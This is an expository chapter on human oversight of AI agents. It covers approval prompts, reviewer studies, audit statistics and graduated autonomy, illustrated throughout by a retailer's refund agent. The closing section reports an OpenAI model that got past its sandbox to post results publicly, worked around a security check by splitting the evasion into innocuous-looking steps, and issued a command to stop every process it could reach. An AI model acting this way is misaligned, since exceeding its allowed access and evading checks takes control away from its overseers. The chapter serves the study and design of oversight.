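So far the supervisor has had to spot the problem, but the agent could instead ask for help before a doubtful step. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model this as a game between an agent and a human. At each step the agent either plays (acts on its own) or asks, while the human, without seeing that choice, either trusts or oversees.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
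|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The agent's action goes ahead | The human may change the action or shut the agent down |

The human can correct the agent only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would make an agent defer when nobody can force it to. The model that proposes the actions stays fixed, and training changes only whether the agent acts on its own or asks.

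The main theorem shows that, under two conditions, if an agent would do better by its own measure by acting alone at some step instead of asking, the change cannot leave the human worse off.

The first condition is that the game is a potential game. This means that one quantity, the potential Φ, tracks the incentives of both players. Whenever either player changes strategy and the other doesn't, the value to the player who changed rises or falls by exactly as much as Φ. Each player's value (the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less) then splits into two parts:

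agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's strategy,

human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's strategy.

The second condition is that the human's extra term does not fall when the agent stops asking, meaning the human gets no separate benefit from the questions themselves.

The proof follows from these two equations. When the agent switches from asking to playing, the human's strategy stays the same, so the agent's extra term doesn't change and its whole gain comes from Φ. The human's value also includes Φ, and by the second condition the human's extra term doesn't fall, so the human gains at least as much as the agent. Suppose the refund agent gains 2 units by paying routine refunds without asking, and the supervisor saves 1 unit of attention by not having to answer its questions. The supervisor then gains 3 units. But if the supervisor had also been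 learning about a new fraud from those questions, and this was worth 5 units, the second condition would fail and the supervisor would end up 2 units worse off (3 − 5).

The theorem's conditions are difficult to meet. The simplest way is to give both players the same reward, which makes the theorem trivial because anything that benefits the agent then benefits the human by definition. Overman and Bayati do this in their main experiments. Their shared reward includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing, so the retailer would need to know which actions are unsafe but not the underlying model's objective.

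They also prove a weaker result for rewards that are only nearly the same. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the human can lose at most 4κ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the limit is 40 units. In one of their experiments, the penalty was 50 units for an unsafe action and 0.1 for asking, so a reward difference no larger than the penalty for asking could allow a loss almost as large as the penalty for an unsafe action.

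In another version, the human can correct the agent only by shutting it down. The two players can then have different rewards, but the human must value the outcome of the agent's proposed action at least as much as the agent does. That rules out the case a retailer would worry about most, in which the agent values a payment more than the retailer does.

### A grid with lava and 144 tool tasks

The experiment with the 50-unit penalty used a 10 × 12 grid. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal by the quickest route, then put lava across that route in three places. Left unchanged, the agent would have walked through all three. When it asked and the human oversaw, the program picked a random move that avoided the lava, to represent a human who recognises danger but doesn't know the way. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1. If an ask-and-oversee step always prevents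 the accident, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident exceeds 0.2 / 50, or 0.4%.

At first, the agent asked and the human oversaw on about half the steps. Accidents stopped within 2,500 rounds of training, and by the end both players were doing so on 28.2% of steps. The result was safe, but oversight was still frequent.

The second experiment used 144 tasks in which an assistant has tools such as email or a payment service, and the user's request leaves out something important. For example, one user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without specifying the amount or whether to buy or sell. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one to act as the agent and one to simulate the human. On 30 tasks outside the training set, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones.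 The simulated human oversaw at 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

The figures are impressive, but the task was narrow. At each step, the models read a description of the situation and answered with one word, without carrying out any tool calls. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had decided in advance which steps were risky. The chance of harm at those steps was between 50% and 95%, whereas a retailer's risks are usually much smaller and harder to see.

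An agent can ask for help only if it recognises that it needs it. The missing trade details are visible in the request, and the refund agent could similarly notice that a customer has not said which of two orders arrived broken. But it would not ask about the £80 refund for the headphones, because it believes that £80 is the price paid, so the harness still has to compare the amount with the receipt.

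Replacing the human with a model also leaves out approval fatigue. *The Oversight Game* acknowledges in its summary for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, that people stop giving useful answers when an AI asks too often. In the game, however, the penalty for asking is always the same and the quality of the correction never declines.

The game has a bad equilibrium as well as a good one. If the human always trusts, asking carries a penalty and changes nothing, so the agent does better by never asking. If the agent never asks, overseeing is equally pointless, so the human does better by always trusting. Neither can improve the outcome alone, even at a step where disaster is likely. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe arrangement exists, so does one with as little oversight as possible, but the players still have to find it. In the grid, the agent began by asking about half the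 time and the human by overseeing about half the time, which gave them many chances to discover that doing both at once improves the outcome. An agent whose supervisor approves everything from the first day would not have those chances.

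## What human reviewers notice and miss

Many supervisors approve nearly everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. One way to test whether they have is to include a dangerous command and see who refuses it.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the purpose and approved an agent's commands as they went along. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.)

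The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The full comparison can be calculated from the published counts.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Using these testers as a second check after the classifier would have added little. They refused only 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those commands looked more innocent.

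The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but not why about five in six testers approved the command when they had barely started. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If testers who click quickly got through more prompts, part of the decline comes from differences between testers rather than fatigue.

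A supervisor at the retailer might do better. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and some may have assumed that no command could do much harm in a test environment. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to support making auto mode the default. The gap is so wide that some of it would probably remain under fairer conditions, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how a supervisor who would be held responsible for a lost database would score.

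Closer reading would not always help, because the text of a command may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, which also overwrites a source file, replacing the code with a comment. In another case, a routine database update also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed both commands, which were exactly what the user had requested. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running each command in a sandbox first and showing the approver a report of its effects, typically under a kilobyte long. For the database update, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough reason to block the command.

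The approver in those tests was a model, but a person needs the same information. The retailer's supervisor has no reason to refuse an £80 refund unless the prompt also shows that the customer paid £65.

### Rejecting plans and approving actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people review plans more carefully than single actions.

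They may, but the two percentages don't establish it. A plan contains many decisions, and a user who dislikes any one of them may reject the whole. Suppose each decision has the same 3% chance of drawing an objection as a single action does. A plan with 16 decisions would then be rejected

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

of the time, without any extra scrutiny. Rejecting a plan also wastes no finished work, and it is often just a way to ask for a better draft. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described planning with an agent as a negotiation over several rounds. One would ask why the agent thought it needed two classes, for example, before letting it write any code.

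Neither percentage shows whether the rejections were right. A 3% rejection rate would be far too high if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, and far too low if one in ten were. Judging reviewers requires knowing how many bad plans and actions they let through. The tester study measured this for actions, but nobody seems to have run the same test on plans.

Reviewing a plan is practical because it happens once per task, before the agent has done anything, and the plan is in ordinary language. But the agent may not carry out the plan correctly. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on the same interviews, warn that developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. In the headphones case, the refund agent's plan would have been to look up the order, check the returns policy and refund what the customer paid. A supervisor would be right to approve that plan, but the agent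 would still have sent £80 instead of £65.

### From approving each step to stepping in

As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer of its actions one by one. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Auto mode did not exist yet, so its classifier was not checking the actions that people no longer approved manually.

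Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around 10 sessions stopped Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.) Anthropic concludes that users change how they oversee Claude but don't stop overseeing it. Beginners rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad action at the approval prompt, while users who have turned off the prompts have to watch and step in.

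That explanation is plausible, but there are others. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February would have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

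People also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or correct something, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had received enough help. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they step in with a correction or missing information in about 3% of turns.

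Watching also works best on short tasks. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 40 minutes, and few people will watch an agent for that long. On Anthropic's public API, where other companies build agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

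Users seem to do much of their correcting after the agent has stopped. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Correcting afterwards works much better for software, where a developer can run the code and discard it, than for refunds, which are harder to undo.

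Users can object to an agent's work often and still miss errors that matter. They objected about equally often whether the agent wrote all the code or only some of it. When the agent wrote nearly all of it, developers objected to half of what it did, but a security scanner still found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines of committed code, compared with 0.15 when the person and the agent shared the writing. The projects may have differed in other ways.

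The agent can do part of this work by stopping to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, and were surprised at how far this fell below Anthropic's figures. The developers they studied were early adopters working in public, and the two teams may have counted questions differently, so it remains unclear how often the agent asks in ordinary use.

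Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It sought approval or confirmation before an action in only 11% of stops. Questions about approaches do more to fit the work to the user's preferences than to prevent errors.

### Three studies of reviewers at work

A person who doesn't watch an agent work has to judge the run from a record, and how the software presents that record could affect their judgment. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

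The first study used the standard display, which lists the plan, every action, summaries and screenshots. Participants supervised three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering food, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed two. Participants also failed to act on some problems they noticed. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not on the official website.

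For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A citation display explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots as evidence. A specification display listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and the assumptions the agent had made. The full record was always available. Participants then judged whether each answer was right.

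| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Reviewers were worst at finding errors with the display that focused on the process and best with the one that focused on the result, though that one also took them longest. Each display had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

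The third study was a fairer test, in which twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard display and four with a new one that linked the specification to the full record. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 seconds with the standard one. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement.

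The next table converts the published averages back into counts, which are more informative. It gives the number of judgements of each kind and, in brackets, the participants' average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Judgement | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 22 (5.05) | 24 (4.71) |
| Rejected a correct answer | 2 (1.50) | 0 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 (3.54) | 13 (4.23) |
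| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 (3.64) | 11 (4.82) |

Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard display, participants who wrongly accepted an answer were much less confident than those who rightly accepted one (3.64 against 5.05). A retailer could therefore send the cases its supervisors are unsure about to a second reviewer. With the new display, participants were at least as confident when they wrongly accepted an answer as when they rightly accepted one.

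These numbers are small, and the statistical evidence is weak. The 95% interval for faster error finding includes zero difference, and the one for higher confidence in missed errors barely excludes it. Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. The researchers prepared the highlights and checklists by hand, and software might do this less well.

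### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that the agent's steps seemed logical, so the result was probably correct. That inference is reasonable for human colleagues, who usually carry out a task competently if they understand it well enough to plan it, but it is less reliable for a language model, which can write a good plan and then misread a number.

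A sensible process is weak evidence when it looks much the same in good runs and bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the refund agent settles 10% of claims wrongly. Its steps look reasonable in 95% of the correct runs and 90% of the wrong ones. After seeing reasonable steps, a supervisor should still put the chance of an error at

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%.

The supervisor has spent several minutes reading and has learned almost nothing about whether the payment is right, but will probably feel more certain.

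Summaries can make this worse by leaving out the detail where the mistake is. A flowchart of the headphones claim would show three sensible steps but not the wrong amount in the last one. Checklists can also mislead when they repeat the agent's own account. In the Magentic-UI studies, if the record wrongly showed that the agent had met a requirement, the display marked it with a green tick, which gave the reviewer no new evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

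Reviewers also tend to check what is easy to check. Participants redid the arithmetic and compared screenshots with the text, but missed errors elsewhere. Omissions are particularly hard to notice, such as a page the agent never opened or a price it never found. Many participants therefore valued the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. For the refund agent, a line such as "Assumed damage; photo did not load" would direct a supervisor to the one step worth checking. The harness should build this list from the record of tool calls wherever it can, since an agent can't list an assumption it hasn't identified.

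Participants' idea of a correct result also changed as they worked. One asked for all the tuna recipes on a website, noticed that the agent had returned five of six, and decided that five were enough. That is reasonable for recipes, but a supervisor who applies the same standard to refunds may approve small errors that the retailer would want corrected.

### What overseers need to know

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues mostly organised their work so that they didn't need to watch the agent. They set limits in advance, agreed a plan, split the job into small pieces and reviewed the result. They rarely monitored the agent while it worked, and relied on rough signs of trouble such as an unusually long run. When they did catch a problem midway, some found it more reliable to restart with a better prompt than to steer the agent back.

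Developers also had trouble reviewing the agents' code. One compared it to somebody else's handwriting, which takes longer to read than your own. Another spent a long time working out where to change a font size. After each fix, developers felt they had to review the code again because the agent might have changed other parts. They coped by taking shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when agents were less capable.

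These accounts suggest that a person's ability to step in depends on what they know before the problem arises. Passi and Singh develop this point in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026 and based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory gives agents ordinary research tasks and then examines the records. Some results looked finished but depended on a shortcut or misaligned data. Passi and Singh conclude that an overseer needs to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, and have some control over its behaviour. Without these, the power to intervene is of little use because the overseer can't tell when to use it.

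They also argue that a more reliable agent can be harder to oversee, because people relax when it is nearly always right. Mitchell and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, known as the irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. They argue that people who hand work over to agents likewise lose the skill to judge it and stop keeping track of the situation, and that beginners may never acquire the skill. Approvals given without much thought may then become training data for the next model.

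This argument is plausible but not yet well tested for agents. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from studies of other kinds of automation or of people using chatbots to write essays. A more direct test would follow the same supervisors for a year, with and without an agent. Samir Passi also co-wrote all three works, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Saving attention without losing the skill

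Reviewing fewer actions saves attention but may cost knowledge. A rough calculation suggests how large the loss would have to be to outweigh the saving. Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 payments, of which 10 are wrong, and borrow the detection rates from the tester study. A supervisor who reviews all 1,000 catches 17% of the errors among the first 50 payments and 5% of the rest:

0.5 × 0.17 + 9.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.56 errors.

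Suppose fixed rules and a monitor pick out 50 payments that include 8 of the 10 errors, and the supervisor reviews only those. At a 17% detection rate, the supervisor catches about 1.4 errors (8 × 0.17), more than twice as many as when reviewing every payment, with a twentieth of the work. Reviewing everything would be better only if the detection rate on the selected payments fell below about 7%. Lost skill could reduce the rate that far, but nobody has measured whether it does.

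The calculation depends on how well the software selects payments for review. If the 50 contained only 3 of the errors, the supervisor would catch about 0.5 on average, slightly fewer than by reviewing everything. Both methods miss most of the errors, so improving what the supervisor sees would help more than changing how many payments they review. If comparing the refund with the receipt raised detection to 80%, the supervisor would catch more than 6 errors in the same 50 reviews.

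It is also unclear whether approving everything preserves any skill. People learn to judge claims by reading the order, looking at the photo and deciding what the customer is owed. A supervisor who clicks "approve" 1,000 times a day gets little practice at this, and the testers became worse at noticing danger as they saw more prompts. The main threat to the skill is handing the claims to an agent, whether a supervisor then approves every payment or one in twenty.

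The retailer can therefore save supervisors' attention by interrupting them only for payments where their judgement could change the outcome. It can maintain their knowledge by having each of them settle a few ordinary claims a week before seeing what the agent proposes. The order matters because people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own, as Mitchell and colleagues note. They also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue.

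Ten claims a week at six minutes each would take a supervisor an hour. That is a modest commitment if it keeps them able to recognise a bad refund, but the retailer would have to measure whether it does, for instance by planting errors among the payments they review. Supervisors also need enough time and authority to act on what they find. Passi and Singh warn that people who lack these become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent. A supervisor with 500 approvals to get through in a shift is in that position, however well they understand the returns policy.

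## Testing the arrangement and widening the agent's freedom

Suppose the retailer's supervisors corrected 12 of the refund agent's 6,000 runs last month. If the agent made 15 mistakes, they missed only 3, but if it made 120, they missed 108. So the retailer can't tell from a low number of interventions whether its oversight works.

Somebody has to check unflagged runs to find the errors the monitor misses, because counting flags won't reveal them. A random sample of 300 unflagged runs would contain about five of the 108 missed errors in the bad month, and probably none of the 3 in the good one. A 50-task pilot before launch is too small for this, since even at the bad month's rate it would contain only one error on average.

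### Two reviewer-hours a day

The agent handles 200 requests a day, and the retailer can spare two hours of a reviewer's time. The retailer might divide those hours like this (all figures are illustrative).

| Task | Number a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments that pause for approval | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Finished runs audited at random | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Planted errors among the paused payments | 1 | 4 | 4 |
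| Planted errors among the audits | 1 | 6 | 6 |

A payment pauses if it exceeds £200, if it is a goodwill payment, if the monitor has flagged the run, or if the agent has not opened a photo it should have checked. A fixed rule already blocks refunds above the price paid, so the reviewer doesn't need to look for those. If 30 payments a day met any of these conditions, approving them would use up both hours and leave no time for audits. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, also treats attention as a limited budget that every escalated action draws on. His fatigue results come from modelling, though, and he presents them as a reason to run a study with people.

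For the audits, software picks 10 of the 188 runs that went through without a pause. The choice has to be random, because if reviewers audited the runs that looked suspicious, they would learn about the monitor's false alarms but very little about its misses.

The auditor settles the claim independently, using the order, the photo and the policy, before looking at what the agent paid. This takes longer than reading the agent's account, but it produces better evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence that would reveal a fault. Supervisors can also do these audits in place of the ordinary claims they settle each week for practice.

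Auditors should work from the original records. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) proposes condensing agents' runs into short ledgers for auditing, but warns that finding no violation in a ledger doesn't prove the agent complied. If the ledger leaves out a fact and the retailer has deleted the original record, no later audit can recover that fact.

### Planted errors

In addition to the audits, which test the agent, the harness plants errors to test the reviewers. Once a day, it adds a false case to the payments awaiting approval, such as a claim whose photo shows the wrong product. The harness discards the payment whatever the reviewer decides, so the test is as harmless as the altered prompts in the tester study. The harness also adds a separate false case to the audits.

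Zhu and Cai recommend testing whether people detect planted errors, and whether they get worse at it when they are tired or supervising several agents at once. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents likewise calls for organisations to audit how effective their human approvals are, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

The retailer should take most of the planted errors from past mistakes, including some that a reviewer missed, because the errors have to resemble real ones and invented ones may be too obvious. It should also record how often reviewers reject correct payments, which the tester study left out. Even then, the measured detection rate may be somewhat too high. With one false case among 13 payments, reviewers see errors more often than they otherwise would, which may keep them more alert.

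### What 300 clean audits support

If a share *p* of the unpaused runs is harmful, the chance that *n* random audits find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 300 clean audits, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the runs are harmful. If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 audits would all come back clean less than 5% of the time. At 10 audits a day, collecting 300 takes 30 days.

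Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, adds that they should ask how thoroughly the trial looked for the side effect. The retailer has to ask this too, because if auditors recognise only a share *s* of harmful runs, the limit rises to about 3 / (*n*·*s*).

The share of planted errors that auditors catch is an estimate of *s*. If they catch 24 of the 30 planted in the month's audits, *s* is about 0.8 and the limit is 1.25%. With only 30 planted errors, the 95% interval for *s* is wide, from about 0.63 to 0.90. At the lower end, the limit would be 1.6%.

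One harmful run among the audits increases the number of runs needed to show that the failure rate is below the target. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing reinforcement-learning systems, requires 45 test runs to support a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, the same method requires 299, 473 and 628 runs, respectively.

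The retailer should choose the number of audits before it starts. If it stops at 300 when all are clean, and otherwise continues to 473 and accepts one error, an agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 7.5% of the time, not 5%. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, warn that a rule that accepts some failures, or that somebody chooses after seeing results, needs its own calculation.

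### Rare errors and new models

A rate of harmful runs just under 1% would still mean nearly two a day among the 188 runs that nobody reviews. That may be tolerable if each costs the retailer £15, but not if each sends £800 to the wrong card. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the retailer would need 30,000 clean audits, which would take more than eight years at 10 a day and over five months even if it audited every unpaused run. For errors this costly, the retailer has to rely on limits that don't depend on the agent's record, such as a cap on each refund or a payment tool that can only return money to the original card.

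The agent will also change long before eight years have passed. Random sampling makes the 3/*n* limit valid for the month the retailer sampled, even if the errors came in clusters. Applying it to the next month assumes that the agent and the claims stay much the same. A new model breaks that assumption, and a rewritten prompt, an extra tool or a new type of product may break it too. When it breaks, the count has to start again. Zhu and Cai recommend linking every result to the versions of the model and harness that produced it.

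A new model may need different supervision even if it is equally accurate, because a system needs less review when its errors are easier to pick out. *READY or Not* (2026) searches for the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target, then tests it on evidence not used in the search. Two systems in the paper differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone, but to reach the same 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

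After restarting the count, the retailer can learn how the new model performs without waiting another month. It can run several hundred past claims through the model in a sandbox, where no money moves, and compare the results with the correct settlements. It can also audit more runs in the first weeks. The old agent's record is still some reason to expect good results from a similar successor, but the 3/*n* calculation can't include it.

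### Relaxing approvals

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from an international meeting on AI safety, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report recommends that people make decisions at defined intervention points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also describes "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation can relax its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The report mostly collects existing practices and recommendations, so it is better evidence that many organisations favour the idea than that the idea works.

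The principle does not specify how much evidence is enough. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common practice of trusting an agent with a type of action after ten clean approvals. After ten clean approvals, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%, at 95% confidence. Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that makes such controls, propose calculating the required number of approvals from the operator's tolerance for risk.

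For the retailer, the number can come from what a review costs and what it saves. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing a payment and *L* the loss from a wrong one. A review saves *p*·*s*·*L* on average, so it stops paying for itself once the error rate *p* falls below *c* / (*s*·*L*). After *n* reviews that found nothing wrong, the retailer can put *p* below about 3 / (*n*·*s*). That is low enough when

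*n* > 3*L* / *c*.

The detection rate *s* cancels out, because reviewers who miss more errors make the record less informative but also make each review less valuable. (The calculation ignores correct payments that a reviewer wrongly blocks, which would favour relaxing sooner.)

If a four-minute review costs £1, the retailer needs about 120 clean reviews before it stops reviewing £40 refunds, and about 900 for £300 refunds. It could start the agent on 25 claims a day, pause every payment for review, and stop reviewing the small refunds within a week. For an action that could leak the customer database and cost £1 million, it would need 3 million clean reviews. No realistic record is that long, so such an action should always need approval. Similarly, Taneja and Weber's system sorts actions into 33 classes, 13 of which are too severe ever to run without approval, however good the agent's record.

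The record has to count what the agent proposed before any correction. If a supervisor changes a refund from £80 to £65, the customer receives the right amount, but the agent has still made an error. A retailer that counted only final outcomes would partly be measuring its supervisors' work, and might remove them because their corrections had made the agent look reliable.

### Easy claims and hard ones

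An agent can build a long clean record on easy work. Suppose a tenth of the unpaused claims are hard because they involve several parcels or an earlier refund. A random sample of 300 would contain about 30 hard claims. The 3/*n* rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If the sample contained no errors, the rule would therefore put the error rate on hard claims only below about 10%. The retailer could truthfully report an overall error rate of "under 1%" while the agent got one hard claim in eleven wrong.

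It could instead draw half the audits from the hard claims. After 300 clean audits, the limit for hard claims would fall to 2%, while the overall limit would rise from 1% to about 1.8%. That seems a good trade if the hard claims also involve more money.

The payments that pause are probably harder still, and the agent's record on the others is weak evidence of how it would handle them. But if supervisors decide what to pay before they see the agent's proposal, each paused payment tests the agent on the kind of work it might later be given more freedom to do. The retailer can then relax approvals for one type of payment at a time, using only the record for that type. Zhu and Cai reach a similar conclusion about agents in general, that a narrow agent with strong evidence may deserve broad use within its scope, while a more capable one may deserve less authority if its actions are hard to verify.

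This still leaves work unlike anything the agent has done before, for which no record exists.

### A model that lost its freedom and regained some of it

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving such work to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that the existing tests had not revealed.

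In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark for training small language models. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model did that, although OpenAI had set up its sandbox to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one got past the restriction in about an hour. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

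In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security check stopped it, it got around the check through steps that could each look acceptable on their own. It had written to the user and in its reasoning that the steps were meant to get around the check. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model.

The persistence of the model helps explain why earlier tests had missed the problem. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four steps that an agent must complete in order. If each attempt at a step succeeds with a small probability *p*, the chance of completing the task within *B* attempts is roughly

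*B*·*p*⁴ if every failure sends the agent back to the start,

(*B*·*p*)⁴ / 24 if the agent keeps its progress.

With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and 100 attempts, the agent is about 40,000 times as likely to complete the task if failures don't erase its progress, though the chance is tiny either way. Now suppose an agent is tested and fails all ten attempts at each of the four steps. We can then be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for 169 further attempts if failures erase its progress, but for only 10 if they don't. These figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, which cannot be checked from the test results.

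OpenAI concluded that checking single actions was no longer enough, and that an overseer also has to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" The refund agent could cause the same problem without any bad intent by issuing three £90 refunds on one £270 order, each below the £200 limit for approval. A fixed rule can catch this by adding up the refunds on each order, but catching sequences that nobody has thought of requires a monitor that reads the whole run.

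Before restoring access, OpenAI made four changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, after finding that its models were worse at this as runs grew longer.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.
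- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see where the monitor had intervened.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that all those they missed were of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has been adjusting them to interrupt less often.

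These results are encouraging but hard to assess. OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders cannot apply the 3/*n* rule to the weeks without a serious incident. It also notes that the model would not necessarily repeat the same behaviour in a replay. A placebo replay without the new safeguards, like the one in *ReplayRCA*, would show how much of the improvement the safeguards caused. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one case that OpenAI rated as low severity, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine. No harm followed because the command timed out. A retailer that rated near misses by their outcome might likewise ignore an £800 refund to the wrong card because the bank happened to reject it.

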